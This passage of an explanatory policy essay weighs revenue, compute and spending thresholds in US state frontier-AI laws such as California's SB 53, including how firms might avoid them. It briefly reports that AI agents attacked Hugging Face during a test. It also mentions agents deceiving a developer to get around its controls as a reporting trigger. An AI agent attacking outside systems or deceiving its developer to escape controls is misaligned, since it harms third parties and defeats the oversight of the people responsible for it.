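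Complying with regulation usually costs small companies more relative to their revenue, because much of the work is the same whatever a company's size. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reported on companies that had carried out the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's checks on financial controls. Those worth more than $1 billion typically paid auditors 13 cents per $100 of revenue, while those worth $75 million or less paid $1.14, nearly nine times as much.

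If a safety framework, risk reports and an audit cost $5 million a year, that would be 10% of the small lab's revenue and 0.01% of OpenAI's at $50 billion a year. But it would be less than 2% of what the small lab spent on its training run.

A startup that cheaply adapts an open model could not afford to spend that much, but none of the three state laws requires it to. The compute threshold already exempts most early-stage startups, so the revenue threshold mainly helps companies with rich investors and little revenue.

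Governments can also make compliance cheaper without removing the duty. They could publish a standard framework for small developers to adapt, or offer free testing at a public institute. Trout lists high upfront costs among the reasons AI companies do too little safety research, and shared tests would reduce those costs for all companies.

### Does danger depend on company size?

A model that can help someone make a weapon is equally dangerous whether its developer earns $50 million or $50 billion. The smaller company may also be less careful, because it is more likely to have too little money to pay the damages it could owe. Exempting companies with low revenue therefore removes safety duties from the companies that liability law influences least.

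California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law. SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions. A yearly review is sensible if small companies catch up gradually, but it could be too slow if a cheaper training method suddenly lets many of them build dangerous models.

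Company size does affect how much harm a model can do in one respect, because a large firm can put a model in front of billions of people within days, and a common fault will then hurt more of them. This is a good reason for stricter rules on widely used products, but a weaker reason to exempt a small lab from rules about weapons or hacking, since one malicious user may be enough to cause serious harm.

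### Would exemptions attract risky work?

Small companies had a reason to stay small under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, because regulators repeatedly postponed some of its requirements for companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million. In a 2009 study, Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found signs that some companies responded by investing less and paying more to their shareholders.

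An AI lab is unlikely to turn away hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to avoid a $5 million bill. The more plausible danger is that large firms will leave risky research to small companies, as Ringleb and Wiggins's study suggests some did with hazardous industrial work.

The state laws prevent the easiest way of avoiding the revenue threshold by counting the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. Google, for example, could not avoid the threshold by moving DeepMind into a subsidiary with no sales. SpaceX's revenue counts towards xAI's, and High-Flyer's would probably count towards DeepSeek's, because the same man controls High-Flyer and DeepSeek.

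If Google bought only a minority stake in a new lab, say 14%, and did not control it, Google's revenue would not count toward the lab's. The lab could train a dangerous model with Google's money and rented chips, and Google could later buy the right to use the model. It would be hard to prove that such a deal was meant to avoid the law, because investors have many other reasons to make one. A test based on the lab's own spending would be harder to escape this way, because the money would count wherever it came from.

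### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that spend a very large amount on AI research and development, and suggest $1 billion a year as an illustration. The duties would apply to the company's overall risk management rather than to each model separately.

They mainly argue that many dangers do not come from releasing one particular model. A company may fail to protect its research from spies, or let unreleased models run its own computers. It may also get dangerous results by combining several models that each fall below a compute threshold. Training compute has also become a poorer guide to capability, because developers can improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power to produce them.

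In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model would have come too late. This supports the case for placing duties on the company as a whole. SB 53 already addresses part of this problem by requiring large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally and send the state a summary, normally every three months. The law combines the two approaches, using a model threshold to determine who is covered and applying some duties to the whole company.

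SB 53's reporting rule is narrower than it sounds, though. A harmful incident generally counts only if someone is hurt or killed or if a catastrophe causes more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face apparently met neither condition, so the rule would have required OpenAI to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that clearly increased the risk of catastrophe.

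A spending threshold would also cover the large company that fine-tuned the model, provided it spent $1 billion a year on AI, but it would miss the small lab that made the original model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works well as long as only rich companies can build the most dangerous systems, and DeepSeek's V3 suggests that this may not last.

The two approaches can be combined. Any developer whose model passes a compute or capability threshold should test it for catastrophic capabilities, protect its weights and report serious incidents, whatever the company's revenue. Companies that spend heavily on AI should also assess their internal use of it and undergo yearly audits. The amount of paperwork and the size of possible fines could depend on the company's size. Under these rules, the small lab would have to test its model before releasing it, and the large firm would have to test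 it again after the fine-tuning.
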